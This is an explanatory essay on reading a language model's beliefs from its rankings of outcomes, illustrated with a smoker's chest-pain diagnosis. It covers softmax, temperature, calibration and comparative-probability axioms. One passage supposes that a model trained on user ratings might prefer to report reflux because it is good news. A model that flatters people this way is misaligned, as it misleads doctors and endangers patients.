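# Reading an AI system's beliefs from how it ranks outcomes

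## What does it mean for an AI system to rank outcomes?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People often ask language models questions whose answers are uncertain, so it matters how sure the model is as well as what it answers. The order in which the model ranks the possible answers is one source of evidence about how sure it is. Philosophers and statisticians have asked since at least the 1930s what such a ranking reveals about a person's degrees of belief, and some of their tools can also be applied to machines.

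A hospital doctor might give a model the symptoms of a 50-year-old smoker who has had chest pain for two hours, along with four possible diagnoses: acid reflux, a heart attack, a strained chest muscle and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). For the common causes of chest pain, *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* (Inoue and Minamino, 2024) quotes figures of 42% for gastrointestinal problems such as reflux, 31% for heart disease caused by poor blood supply, and 28% for disorders of muscle and bone. An embolism is not among these, but if the doctor misses one, the patient may die.

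We could infer the model's ranking of the four diagnoses from its token probabilities, its choices between pairs of diagnoses, the probabilities it states, or what it does next. These methods may give different rankings.

### Four places to read an ordering

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

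P(token i) = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₙ))

Here fᵢ is the logit of token i, and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token, usually one with a high probability, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in". After these words, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

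A researcher can rank the diagnoses by labeling them A to D, asking for the letter alone and comparing the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose the logits are 3 for reflux, 2 for heart attack, 1.5 for muscle strain and 0 for embolism. A softmax over those four gives about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) score candidate diagnoses this way, by the log probability of each option letter. Each letter is a single token in the main models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers, so a researcher doesn't have to add up the probabilities of several spellings.

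The method still has weaknesses. A model may give a higher probability to a particular letter or position in the list, regardless of which diagnosis is there. This is one reason Liao and colleagues do not treat their scores as "calibrated diagnostic probabilities". Another difficulty arises when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the probability of a letter at the first step is not the probability that the model will finally choose that letter.

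In a forced choice, the researcher offers the model two diagnoses and makes it pick one, so there is no need to see any probabilities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a careful version of this procedure. The researcher labels the two items in each pair with random letters, presents the pair in both orders and in several wordings, and repeats every prompt a number of times. The researcher then discards replies that match neither label and counts how often each item wins. Four diagnoses make six pairs, so with two orders, three wordings and ten repeats, the procedure takes 360 queries. The wording of the question matters a good deal, because "Which is more likely?" and "Which would you rather report?" are different questions but produce tables of wins that look alike.

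A model can also state its probabilities outright. It can give a probability with its answer or rate an answer that someone else proposes, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) explains when it compares these statements with token probabilities. The scale can be coarse. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten ordered classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range, so diagnoses with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.18 would tie.

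A model's stated number is generated text, not a direct report of its token probabilities. When a model writes "60", it generates the number from a softmax over possible next tokens, and *ConfTuner* (2025) works with that distribution over the numbers from 0 to 100. Nothing in this process forces the "60" to match the 0.61 that the same model gave to the letter A.

An observer can also infer a ranking from a model's actions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a setting in which a model chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, while the costs are added up, before it commits to a diagnosis. With the smoker, a model might first order a blood test for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. That choice would be weak evidence that the model ranks a heart attack first, because the test bears on two of the four diagnoses. Inoue and Minamino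 point out that troponin can also rise with a pulmonary embolism. Actions are easier to interpret when the model has fewer to choose from. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) let a model diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. They ask for the model's probability in a separate conversation, so that neither reply can influence the other.

### Outcomes, events and orderings

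An outcome is one of a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. The four diagnoses fit this definition only if we assume the smoker has exactly one of them. Real patients may have none of them or several, so a careful list would add "something else" and "more than one of these".

An event is a set of outcomes. "Heart attack or embolism" is an event, and so is "anything except reflux". Four outcomes make sixteen events, including the impossible event, which contains no outcomes, and the certain event, which contains all four. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* similarly treats propositions as sets of possible worlds, and "at least as likely as" as a relation between propositions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) applies the idea to language models. In their account, exactly one answer to a question is correct in each world,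 and a model's credence in an answer (its degree of belief, as a number between 0 and 1) is the total probability of the worlds where that answer is correct.

Matta and colleagues distinguish credence from how often a model produces an answer. Credence concerns uncertainty about the world, whereas the frequency reflects the random choice of tokens, and equating the two requires a further assumption.

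An ordering is complete if, for any X and Y, either X ranks at least as high as Y or Y ranks at least as high as X. A complete ordering can include ties, but it can't leave any pair uncompared, as people often do. Konek, for example, has no opinion on whether copper topping one price in 2025 is likelier than nickel topping another, which is different from finding the two equally likely. An ordering is transitive if, whenever X ranks at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, X also ranks at least as high as Z. Suppose a model puts reflux above heart attack, heart attack above muscle strain, and muscle strain above reflux. That ranking isn't transitive, and it can't be written as a list because each diagnosis would have to appear above itself.

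Whether an ordering can fail to be complete or transitive depends on how it was obtained. Token probabilities and stated percentages are numbers, so any single set of them yields a complete and transitive ordering, regardless of the model. Forced choices can produce a cycle, which violates transitivity. They can also hide incompleteness, since a model that has no basis for comparing two diagnoses must still pick one, and a roughly even split of wins looks the same as a judgment that the two are tied.

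Ordinal information gives only the order, while cardinal information also gives the sizes of the differences or ratios. Halving all four logits in the example changes the softmax probabilities from 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03 to 0.43, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.10. The order stays the same, but the probability of an embolism rises from 3% to 10%. Such a difference can change what a person should do. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, by Titelbaum, describes a job applicant who has a firm offer from one university and hopes for a better post at another. A friend at the second university tells the applicant that two candidates are left and that she is more confident in the applicant than in the rival. Before turning down the firm offer, the applicant would want to know how much more confident she is, because a 51–49 split might not be enough.

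### Belief orderings and preference orderings

A belief ordering ranks outcomes or events by how likely the system considers them, while a preference ordering ranks outcomes or options by how much the system favours them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as comparative evaluations, which concern value rather than fact. Both kinds of ordering can be complete and transitive, so a ranked list alone does not show whether it reflects the system's beliefs or its preferences.

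In the chest-pain example, suppose the model has the first set of credences above, with reflux at 0.61 and heart attack at 0.22, and must report one of the two. A false report of a heart attack carries a loss of 1 unit, for unnecessary tests, a missed heart attack carries a loss of 100, and other errors carry none. Reporting a heart attack then has an expected loss of 0.78 × 1 = 0.78, while reporting reflux has an expected loss of 0.22 × 100 = 22. The model therefore ranks reporting a heart attack above reporting reflux, although it assigns reflux nearly three times the probability. With these losses, the ranking would reverse only if the probability of a heart attack fell below about 1%.

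Doctors reason in much the same way. Al-Azri (2020), in *How to think like an emergency care provider*, describes a strategy of ruling out the worst case first. For chest pain, the worst cases include acute coronary syndromes (the group to which heart attacks belong) and pulmonary embolism, but not reflux or a pulled muscle. According to *Validation of a diagnostic probability function*, only a minority of patients with chest pain have a life-threatening disease, but emergency clinicians begin testing for acute coronary syndrome at very low thresholds. The paper links this caution to the number and expense of malpractice claims, a motive unrelated to how likely the disease is.

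A model could just as well have the opposite preference. Developers commonly train models on users' ratings of their replies, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that such training makes models better at telling people what they want to hear. A model trained this way might prefer to report reflux because it is good news.

In the standard theory of decision, which Yamin and colleagues take as their starting point, an agent picks the action a with the largest value of

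Σ P(θ) · u(a, θ)

where θ runs over the possible states of the patient, P(θ) is the agent's credence in each state, and u(a, θ) is the value of taking action a in that state. Belief enters through P and preference through u. An observer who sees only the action sees the two multiplied together.

Some philosophers would say that this overstates the distinction. Konek reports that for Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, being more confident of X than of Y means roughly preferring a dollar bet on X to a dollar bet on Y, so a belief ordering is a special kind of preference ordering. Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce hold that confidence is a separate judgement that helps explain preferences but is not itself a preference. For example, two people in a state of nirvana could be indifferent between all prospects and still disagree about which is more likely. The second view is more practical for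 language models. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model cannot collect a dollar, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Bets are therefore a poor way to isolate a model's beliefs, if it has any.

### What makes an ordering faithful

Accuracy and calibration are both separate from faithfulness. A system is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are correct. Matta and colleagues show that calibration can be a weak requirement. A model that diagnoses 70% of its patients correctly and assigns 70% to every diagnosis is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't be used to tell which diagnoses are more likely to be correct. Halving the logits would change the model's calibration without changing how it ranks the diagnoses.

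An ordering can be faithful to a model's beliefs even if those beliefs are wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy one of their conditions for calling something inside a model a belief, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Yamin and colleagues don't require accuracy, since a decision maker can sincerely hold a mistaken belief. Their approach is better for reading a model's uncertainty. A doctor who learned from a bad textbook may rank diagnoses badly, but the ranking can still reflect what that doctor expects.

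A faithful ordering is stable across ways of asking, ranks by likelihood and not by something else, and governs what the system does. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold:

- **Stability fails.** The model ranks reflux as likelier than muscle strain when the prompt mentions "chest pain" and reverses them for "pain in the chest", and in each conversation its advice follows the ranking it has just given.
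- **Likelihood fails.** Under every wording the model puts heart attack first and orders its tests to match, but the ranking is one of danger.
- **Conduct fails.** The model gives the same sincere ranking by likelihood however the doctor asks, and orders the same tests for every patient regardless of it.

An AI system's ranking should stay the same when a question is reworded with synonyms, and when the options are reordered or given different letters. It should also stay the same when the system is asked for percentages instead of choices between pairs, as long as each question is about likelihood.

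A model's ranking can govern its actions even if the model doesn't always act on the outcome it ranks likeliest. It can test for a heart attack while ranking reflux as likelier, as the earlier calculation showed. But its actions must respond when the likelihoods change. Yamin and colleagues call a belief "action-guiding" if the probability of choosing each action shifts systematically with it. If new symptoms raised the model's credence in an embolism from 3% to 30% but made it no more likely to order a lung scan, the ranking would not be governing what the model does.

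## How much uncertainty does a ranking of outcomes record?

If a model's ranking of the smoker's four diagnoses is faithful, we know the model gives reflux the highest probability. We don't know whether that probability is close to 100% or barely above the other three, because the ranking could be the same either way.

### The probabilities that fit a ranking

The algebra is easier with three outcomes. Let A, B and C have probabilities a, b and c, with A at the top of the ranking and C at the bottom. Then a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ 0, and the three numbers add up to 1. We can rewrite any distribution that meets these conditions as

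(a, b, c) = (a − b) × (1, 0, 0) + 2(b − c) × (1/2, 1/2, 0) + 3c × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

Because the ranking means that a ≥ b ≥ c, the three weights, a − b, 2(b − c) and 3c, are never negative, and they add up to a + b + c, which is 1. So every distribution that fits the ranking is a mixture (a weighted average) of (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Every mixture of these three also fits the ranking, because none of them gives a lower-ranked outcome more probability than a higher-ranked one, and averaging preserves that order. For example, the distribution (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) has weights of 0.43, 0.30 and 0.27.

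The probability distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and those that fit a given ranking fill a smaller triangle inside it. The corners of the smaller triangle are certainty in the top outcome, an even split between the top two, and an even split among all three. Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, give the general version for voters' shares of the total vote. The n! possible rankings of n outcomes divide the space of distributions into n! equal parts. Each part has n corners, which are certainty in the top outcome and even splits among the top two, the top three and so on up to all n.

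A ranking of four diagnoses excludes 23 out of every 24 probability distributions over them, but the rest range from certainty in the top-ranked diagnosis to an even split among all four. Erreygers and Miranda, in *A study of the set of probability measures compatible with comparative judgements*, point out that the even split satisfies any list of judgments of the form "this outcome is at least as likely as that one". A researcher could therefore collect every pairwise comparison of single outcomes and still be unable to exclude the even split.

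In a ranking of n outcomes, the top outcome can have any probability from 1/n to 1, and the outcome in place k can have any probability from 0 to 1/k when k is 2 or more. For the smoker, reflux could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, heart attack from 0% to 50%, muscle strain from 0% to 33%, and embolism from 0% to 25%.

Entropy is a standard measure of how much uncertainty a distribution contains:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

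An outcome with zero probability contributes nothing to the entropy. Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The three corners have entropies of 0, 1 and log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits, and the last is the highest possible with three outcomes. Entropy varies smoothly between the corners, so a distribution that fits the ranking can have any entropy from zero to the maximum. Forbidding ties makes almost no difference. Both (0.997, 0.002, 0.001) and (0.335, 0.333, 0.332) rank the outcomes strictly as A, B, C, and their entropies are about 0.03 and 1.58 bits.

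### The centre as a best guess

Someone who has only the ranking but needs numbers could use the centre of the set, which is the average of the corners. For three outcomes it is (11/18, 5/18, 2/18), or about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). Boratyn and colleagues give the probability in place k, for any number of outcomes, as

(1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

For the four diagnoses this comes to about 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%.

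The centre is a fair guess if we considered every distribution equally likely before we saw the ranking. The ranking then rules out the distributions that don't fit and leaves the rest equally likely, so the centre gives the expected value of each probability. However, it slightly overestimates the uncertainty. The centre's entropy is 1.30 bits, while the average entropy of the distributions that fit is about 1.20 bits on the same assumption.

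It is hard to say whether that assumption is realistic. Decision analysts face a similar problem when they have to turn a person's ranking of criteria, such as price and safety, into weights that add up to 1. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* evaluates three formulas for this and finds the centre, known there as the rank order centroid, the most accurate. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight methods with weights that analysts had elicited in real cases, and finds that methods other than the centre came closest. One of the best made each weight 0.716 times the one above it. With three criteria this gives about (0.45, 0.32, 0.23), which is much more even than the centre. These results show that the centre can be a poor guess even when it does well in simulations, though they aren't evidence about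 language models because the weights measure importance, not probability.

We could also represent a believer by all the distributions that agree with the believer's orderings, instead of picking one. Snow (2013) does this in *Intuitions about Ordered Beliefs Leading to Probabilistic Models*, and attributes to the believer only the comparisons on which all of those distributions agree. This avoids inventing precision, but for the smoker, we can then say only that the probability of an embolism is between 0% and 25%.

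### Changing the temperature

Many language models have a setting called temperature, which changes how confident the output probabilities are without changing their order. The program divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies the softmax:

P(i) = exp(fᵢ/T) / (exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(fₙ/T))

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the results are:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
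|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 |

The ratio of the probabilities of outcomes i and j is exp((fᵢ − fⱼ)/T), where f is an outcome's score and T is the temperature. At any positive temperature, this ratio is above 1 exactly when fᵢ is larger than fⱼ, so the ranking is the same at every temperature. The distribution approaches (1, 0, 0) as the temperature falls toward zero and an even split as it rises toward infinity. Changing the temperature can therefore move the entropy through nearly its whole range without changing the ranking.

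Researchers correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which changes a model's probabilities but not its ranking of outcomes. They choose the temperature that best matches the model's confidence to its accuracy on questions with known answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this the simplest and most effective way to recalibrate a trained model. The corrections can be very large. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests language models as content moderators, finds best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. In a decision between two options, a temperature of 2.7 reduces a probability of 99% to 85%, and a temperature of 9.0 reduces it to 62%.

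The same correction works on probabilities that a model writes in its answers, once a researcher converts them to logits. On the medical questions of the MedQA benchmark, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fits a temperature of about 47.9, which compresses stated confidences of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to about 62%. The order of the answers by confidence stays the same, so a person who saw only that order could not tell that the original numbers were so far off.

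Changing the temperature can't correct a wrong ranking. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asks models whether one thing directly causes another, then rescales their "Yes" and "No" logits. Higher temperatures improved Gemma-31B's calibration but didn't change which label had the larger logit, so they corrected none of its wrong answers.

With more than two options, changing the temperature preserves the order of answers within a question but can change which question the model is more confident about. Suppose the logits are (1, 0, 0) for one question and (0.5, 0, −10) for another. At temperature 1, the top answers have probabilities of 0.58 and 0.62, so the model is more confident about the second question. At temperature 0.25, they have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.88, so it is more confident about the first. The choice of temperature can therefore affect which answers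 someone holds back for low confidence.

### Ranking outcomes does not rank events

So far the comparisons have been between single outcomes. A doctor may also want to compare events, for example whether reflux is likelier than all the other diagnoses together. Consider two distributions over A, B and C:

- In (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), A is less likely than "B or C", by 0.45 to 0.55.
- In (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), A is more likely than "B or C", by 0.60 to 0.40.

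Ranking three outcomes A, B, C from most to least likely doesn't determine whether A is likelier than B and C together. This is the only comparison between events that the ranking leaves open. OEIS's *Number of comparative probability orderings on n elements*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the two possible orderings of events, which differ only in that comparison.

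The number of event orderings that agree with a given ranking of outcomes grows very quickly with the number of outcomes. In *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, Maclagan counts the orderings that have no ties and come from some set of probabilities. There are 14 for four outcomes, 516 for five, 124,187 for six and 214,580,603 for seven.

Some comparisons of events do follow from the ranking. Event E is at least as likely as event F under every distribution that fits the ranking if and only if, for every k, E includes at least as many of the top k outcomes as F does. At the corner where the top k outcomes share the probability equally, an event's probability is the number of its outcomes among those k, divided by k. The condition therefore means that E is at least as likely as F at every corner. The difference between their probabilities is a sum of outcome probabilities with plus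 and minus signs, so if it is at least zero at every corner, it is at least zero for every mixture of the corners.

The smoker's top four diagnoses, from most to least likely, are reflux, heart attack, muscle strain and embolism. "Reflux or muscle strain" must be at least as likely as "heart attack or embolism", because reflux ranks above heart attack and muscle strain ranks above embolism. But the ranking doesn't determine whether "reflux or embolism" is more likely than "heart attack or muscle strain", because reflux ranks above both heart attack and muscle strain, while embolism ranks below both.

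In *Inferring Probability Comparisons*, Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard prove an equivalent rule that also works when the ranking leaves some outcomes uncompared. E is at least as likely as F if we can pair each outcome in F with its own outcome in E that ranks at least as high. In their example, a driver picking up a friend at an airport doesn't know which airline the friend took. The driver knows that United is more likely than Delta, Delta more likely than Southwest, and American more likely than Frontier. One terminal serves United and American, and the other serves Delta, Southwest and Frontier.

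Under some earlier rules for extending a ranking to events, the driver should go to the first terminal, because every airline at the second has a more likely counterpart at the first. But those rules count United twice, once against Delta and once against Southwest. If the probabilities are 40% for United, 30% for Delta, 20% for Southwest, 7% for American and 3% for Frontier, the second terminal is the better choice by 53% to 47%. The first terminal is better under other probabilities with the same ranking, so the driver can't decide from the ranking alone.

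Changing the temperature keeps individual outcomes in the same order, but it can reorder events, which are sets of outcomes. A language model can express one diagnosis in several ways, such as "reflux" and "acid reflux", so the probability of a meaning is the total probability of the strings that express it. Suppose one meaning has a single string with a logit of 1, and another has two strings with logits of 0.5 each. The second meaning is likelier at temperature 1, by a ratio of about 3.3 to 2.7, but the first is likelier at temperature 0.5, by about 7.4 to 5.4. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, find that adjusting a single temperature for tokens improves both calibration over meanings and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from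 wrong ones. Discrimination depends on order, so the order must have changed for it to improve.

### Big-stepped probabilities

There is one kind of distribution for which the ranking of outcomes determines every comparison of events. Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, call probabilities "big-stepped" if each outcome is more probable than all the lower-ranked outcomes together. (They also define a version that allows ties, which I leave aside here.) In symbols, with the outcomes in order from the likeliest down,

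pᵢ > pᵢ₊₁ + pᵢ₊₂ + … + pₙ for every i

Removing the outcomes that two different events E and F share lowers both probabilities by the same amount, so it doesn't change which event is more probable. Suppose the highest-ranked remaining outcome belongs to E. Because the probabilities are big-stepped, that outcome is more probable than all the lower outcomes together. Everything left in F ranks below it, so E is more probable than F. This argument uses only the order of the outcomes, not their exact probabilities, which proves the claim.

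The procedure is the same as comparing two binary numbers, where the leftmost digit that differs decides which is larger. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011) uses the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With four outcomes, each of the sixteen events has a different total weight from 0 to 15. Dividing the outcomes' weights by 15 gives probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

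The smoker's original probabilities, 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, are also big-stepped. Halving the logits gives 0.43, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.10, which are not big-stepped because 0.43 is less than the sum of the other three. Probabilities are big-stepped whenever each is at most half the one above it, which happens when neighbouring logits differ by at least 0.69 times the temperature. A low enough temperature therefore makes the probabilities big-stepped for any ranking without ties.

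A ranking doesn't show whether the probabilities behind it are big-stepped, meaning that each outcome is more probable than all the lower-ranked ones combined. If every distribution that fits the ranking is equally likely, the big-stepped share is n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). That is 75% for three outcomes, 37.5% for four, about 12% for five and about 0.2% for seven. It would therefore be unwise to assume big steps for a long list of outcomes without separate evidence.

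A researcher could get some of that evidence by asking the model to compare a single outcome with a set of outcomes. With three outcomes, it would be enough to ask whether A is more likely than "B or C". *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies orderings that make this kind of comparison.

Even if each outcome is more probable than all lower-ranked outcomes combined, the ranking mostly does not determine how uncertain the model is. With three outcomes, the entropy can be anywhere from zero to just under 1.5 bits, the entropy of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Without the condition, the maximum is 1.58 bits. We could therefore know how the model ranks all eight events that can be formed from the three outcomes and still not know whether it is nearly certain.

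### Which decisions need a number?

If a model must name one diagnosis and all mistakes are equally bad, it should name the most likely one, and the ranking is enough to identify it. The ranking is also enough for choosing a shortlist of two, because the top two are the pair most likely to include the right diagnosis. If each test costs the same and confirms or excludes a single diagnosis, testing in ranked order minimizes the expected number of tests. If the costs differ, the best order also depends on how much more likely one diagnosis is than another.

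A rule such as "treat for A if its probability exceeds 50%" needs a numerical probability. This would be the right rule if treating a patient who doesn't have A were exactly as bad as failing to treat one who does. The probability of A is 45% in one of the two distributions above and 60% in the other, so the rule leads to opposite decisions even though both distributions fit the same ranking. Using the centre, where the probability of A is 61%, would mean always treating. If all the distributions that fit the ranking are equally likely, that would be wrong a quarter of the time.

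The ranking alone can show whether an outcome's probability is above or below some thresholds. The second-ranked outcome has a probability of at most 50%, and the third-ranked at most 1/3. With four outcomes, the top one has a probability of at least 25%, so a doctor who treats a condition when its probability reaches 20% can treat the top-ranked one.

Kelsey (1993), in *Choice under Partial Uncertainty*, examines which decision rules are available to someone who knows which states are more likely than others but has no probabilities. There are three main kinds: rules that judge each action by its worst result, rules that judge it by its best result, and rules that choose the action with the highest payoff in the most likely state. In the earlier example, where missing a heart attack has a loss of 100 and falsely reporting one has a loss of 1, judging by the worst result favours reporting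 a heart attack, but judging by the most likely state favours reporting reflux. The best result of either report is no loss, so judging by the best result favours neither.

If we know the losses, we can compare actions by checking the corners, as with events. One action is at least as good as another under every distribution that fits the ranking if its average loss is no higher over the top outcome, the top two, the top three and all four. Reporting reflux has average losses of 0, 50, 33 and 25, and reporting a heart attack has average losses of 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. Reporting a heart attack is better at every corner except the one where reflux is certain. The ranking allows probabilities very close to that corner, so it doesn't quite determine which report is better.

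## When does a ranking of events correspond to probabilities?

A complete and transitive ranking of single outcomes always fits some set of probabilities, but a ranking of events may fit none. Suppose a model ranks reflux as more likely than a heart attack, but "heart attack or embolism" as more likely than "reflux or embolism". No set of probabilities fits both judgments, because including embolism adds the same amount to each side. We therefore can't infer the model's probabilities from this ranking.

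### De Finetti's conditions

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed five conditions that a ranking of events should meet. Konek states them in terms of "at least as likely as":

1. The certain event is strictly more likely than the impossible event.
2. Every event is at least as likely as the impossible event.
3. The ranking is transitive.
4. The ranking is complete.
5. If event Z shares no outcomes with X or Y, then X is at least as likely as Y exactly when "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z".

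For the smoker, the first condition means that "one of the four diagnoses" ranks above "none of the four", and the second means that nothing ranks below "none of the four". Transitivity and completeness together mean that all sixteen events fit into one ranked list, possibly with ties. The fifth condition is additivity, which the model in the opening example violates.

The earlier result that "reflux or muscle strain" ranks above "heart attack or embolism" also follows from additivity. Reflux ranks above heart attack, so adding muscle strain to both puts "reflux or muscle strain" above "heart attack or muscle strain". Muscle strain ranks above embolism, so adding heart attack to both puts "heart attack or muscle strain" above "heart attack or embolism". As Snow notes, the conditions also imply that negating two events reverses their order. If a heart attack is more likely than an embolism,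 "anything except an embolism" is more likely than "anything except a heart attack".

Every ranking that comes from probabilities meets all five conditions. In 1951, de Finetti conjectured the converse, that every ranking that meets the conditions fits some probabilities. This is true for up to four outcomes, which covers the smoker's four diagnoses, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it is false for five.

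### The five-outcome counterexample

Number the outcomes from 1 to 5, and suppose a ranking of events includes these four comparisons, where "below" means "less likely than":

- {4} is below {1, 3}
- {2, 3} is below {1, 4}
- {1, 5} is below {3, 4}
- {1, 3, 4} is below {2, 5}

On the left-hand side, outcomes 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice, and outcomes 2 and 5 each appear once. The same is true of the right-hand side. If we add up the probabilities of the four events on either side, we therefore get the same total:

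2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅

But each event on the left is supposed to be less probable than the one on the right, so the left-hand total should be smaller. No probabilities can satisfy all four comparisons.

We can build a complete ranking that contains these comparisons and still meets de Finetti's conditions. We start with probabilities of 7%, 11%, 20%, 25% and 37% for outcomes 1 to 5. These agree with every comparison above except the one between {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5}, which have probabilities of 52% and 48%. No other event has a probability from 48% to 52%, so these two are next to each other in the ranking. We then swap them and leave everything else in place.

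After the swap, the ranking is still a single list, so it is complete and transitive. Additivity can't rule out the swap either. The two events share no outcomes and together contain all five, so we can't add an outcome to both or remove one from both, and additivity doesn't connect this comparison to any other.

Any three of the four comparisons are consistent with some assignment of probabilities, so a researcher who checked a model's answers two or three at a time would find no inconsistency.

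### Scott's condition

According to *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014), Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also worked out what de Finetti's conditions lacked. The logician Dana Scott simplified their answer in 1964. Take two lists of events, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, in which each outcome belongs to as many of the Xs as of the Ys. Events can repeat within a list. Scott's condition is that if every Xᵢ is at least as likely as the matching Yᵢ, then each Xᵢ must be exactly as likely as its Yᵢ.

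Konek explains the idea by counting how many events in each list turn out to be true. If the lists are balanced, both contain the same number of true events whichever outcome occurs. So it would make no sense to consider every X at least as likely as the Y it is paired with, and some X more likely than its Y.

Scott proved that a complete ranking of a finite set of events fits some probability distribution if and only if it meets this condition and the first two of de Finetti's. Together, these conditions imply transitivity and additivity. The balanced lists used to derive additivity are X and "Y or Z" on one side, and Y and "X or Z" on the other.

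It is easy to see why the condition is necessary. Adding up the probabilities of the events in balanced lists gives the same total for both, so one list can't have the higher probability in some pair without having the lower one in another. To see why it is also sufficient, we can write each comparison as a row of numbers. An outcome gets 1 if it belongs only to the more likely event, −1 if it belongs only to the less likely one, and 0 otherwise. The counterexample becomes:

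| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} above {4} | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| {1, 4} above {2, 3} | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| {3, 4} above {1, 5} | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| {2, 5} above {1, 3, 4} | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Probabilities fit a comparison if multiplying each entry in its row by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results gives a positive number. If we think of the rows as points in space, fitting every comparison means finding a flat surface through the origin that has all the points on one side. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* describes how Scott used the theorem that either such a surface exists or some of the rows, repeated as often as necessary, add up to zero in every column. In the second case, the comparisons form balanced lists without being ties, which Scott's condition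 forbids, so the surface must exist. Ties need a little more care because their rows lie on the surface itself. De Finetti's first two conditions ensure that the numbers defining the surface are not negative and not all zero, so dividing them by their total gives probabilities.

*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes Scott's condition as infinitely many axioms, because the lists of events can have any length. A computer can search directly for probabilities that fit all the comparisons, so a researcher doesn't need to check the axioms one by one. The search uses linear programming, a standard method for solving problems made up of linear inequalities.

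### How many distributions fit

A finite ranking of events that fits one distribution usually fits many. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and a model ranks A above B, B above C, and "B or C" above A. This determines every comparison among the eight events, but the probability of A could be anything between 1/3 and 1/2. For example, A, B and C could have probabilities (0.49, 0.26, 0.25) or (0.35, 0.33, 0.32). When there are no ties, a small enough change in the probabilities never changes the ranking. Ties can make the distribution unique. If all three outcomes rank equally, each must have probability 1/3.

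To get exactly one distribution more generally, we need many more events. Leonard Savage, who derived the comparisons from preferences between actions, assumed that whenever Y is more likely than X, we can divide all the possibilities into finitely many parts so unlikely that adding any one of them to X still leaves X less likely than Y. Four diagnoses are too few to meet this condition, but we can meet it by combining them with a long series of coin tosses.

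Snow describes a related approach that uses events with known probabilities. A doctor could tell the model about a fair lottery with 100 tickets and ask whether a heart attack is more likely than one of the first 10 tickets winning, then one of the first 20, and so on. If the model ranks a heart attack above a win for the first 21 tickets and below a win for the first 23, it gives a heart attack a probability between 21% and 23%. More tickets would narrow the range. This gets numerical probabilities from rankings alone, but only if the model treats the tickets as equally likely to win and can compare a diagnosis with a lottery as consistently as it compares two diagnoses.

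### When some events can't be compared

Completeness is a demanding condition. In Konek's example, a game show hides a car behind one of three doors, a, b or c. The contestant is more confident in a than in b, and in b than in c, but has no opinion about anything else. This ranking is incomplete. It also violates additivity, because the contestant doesn't rank "a or c" above "b or c".

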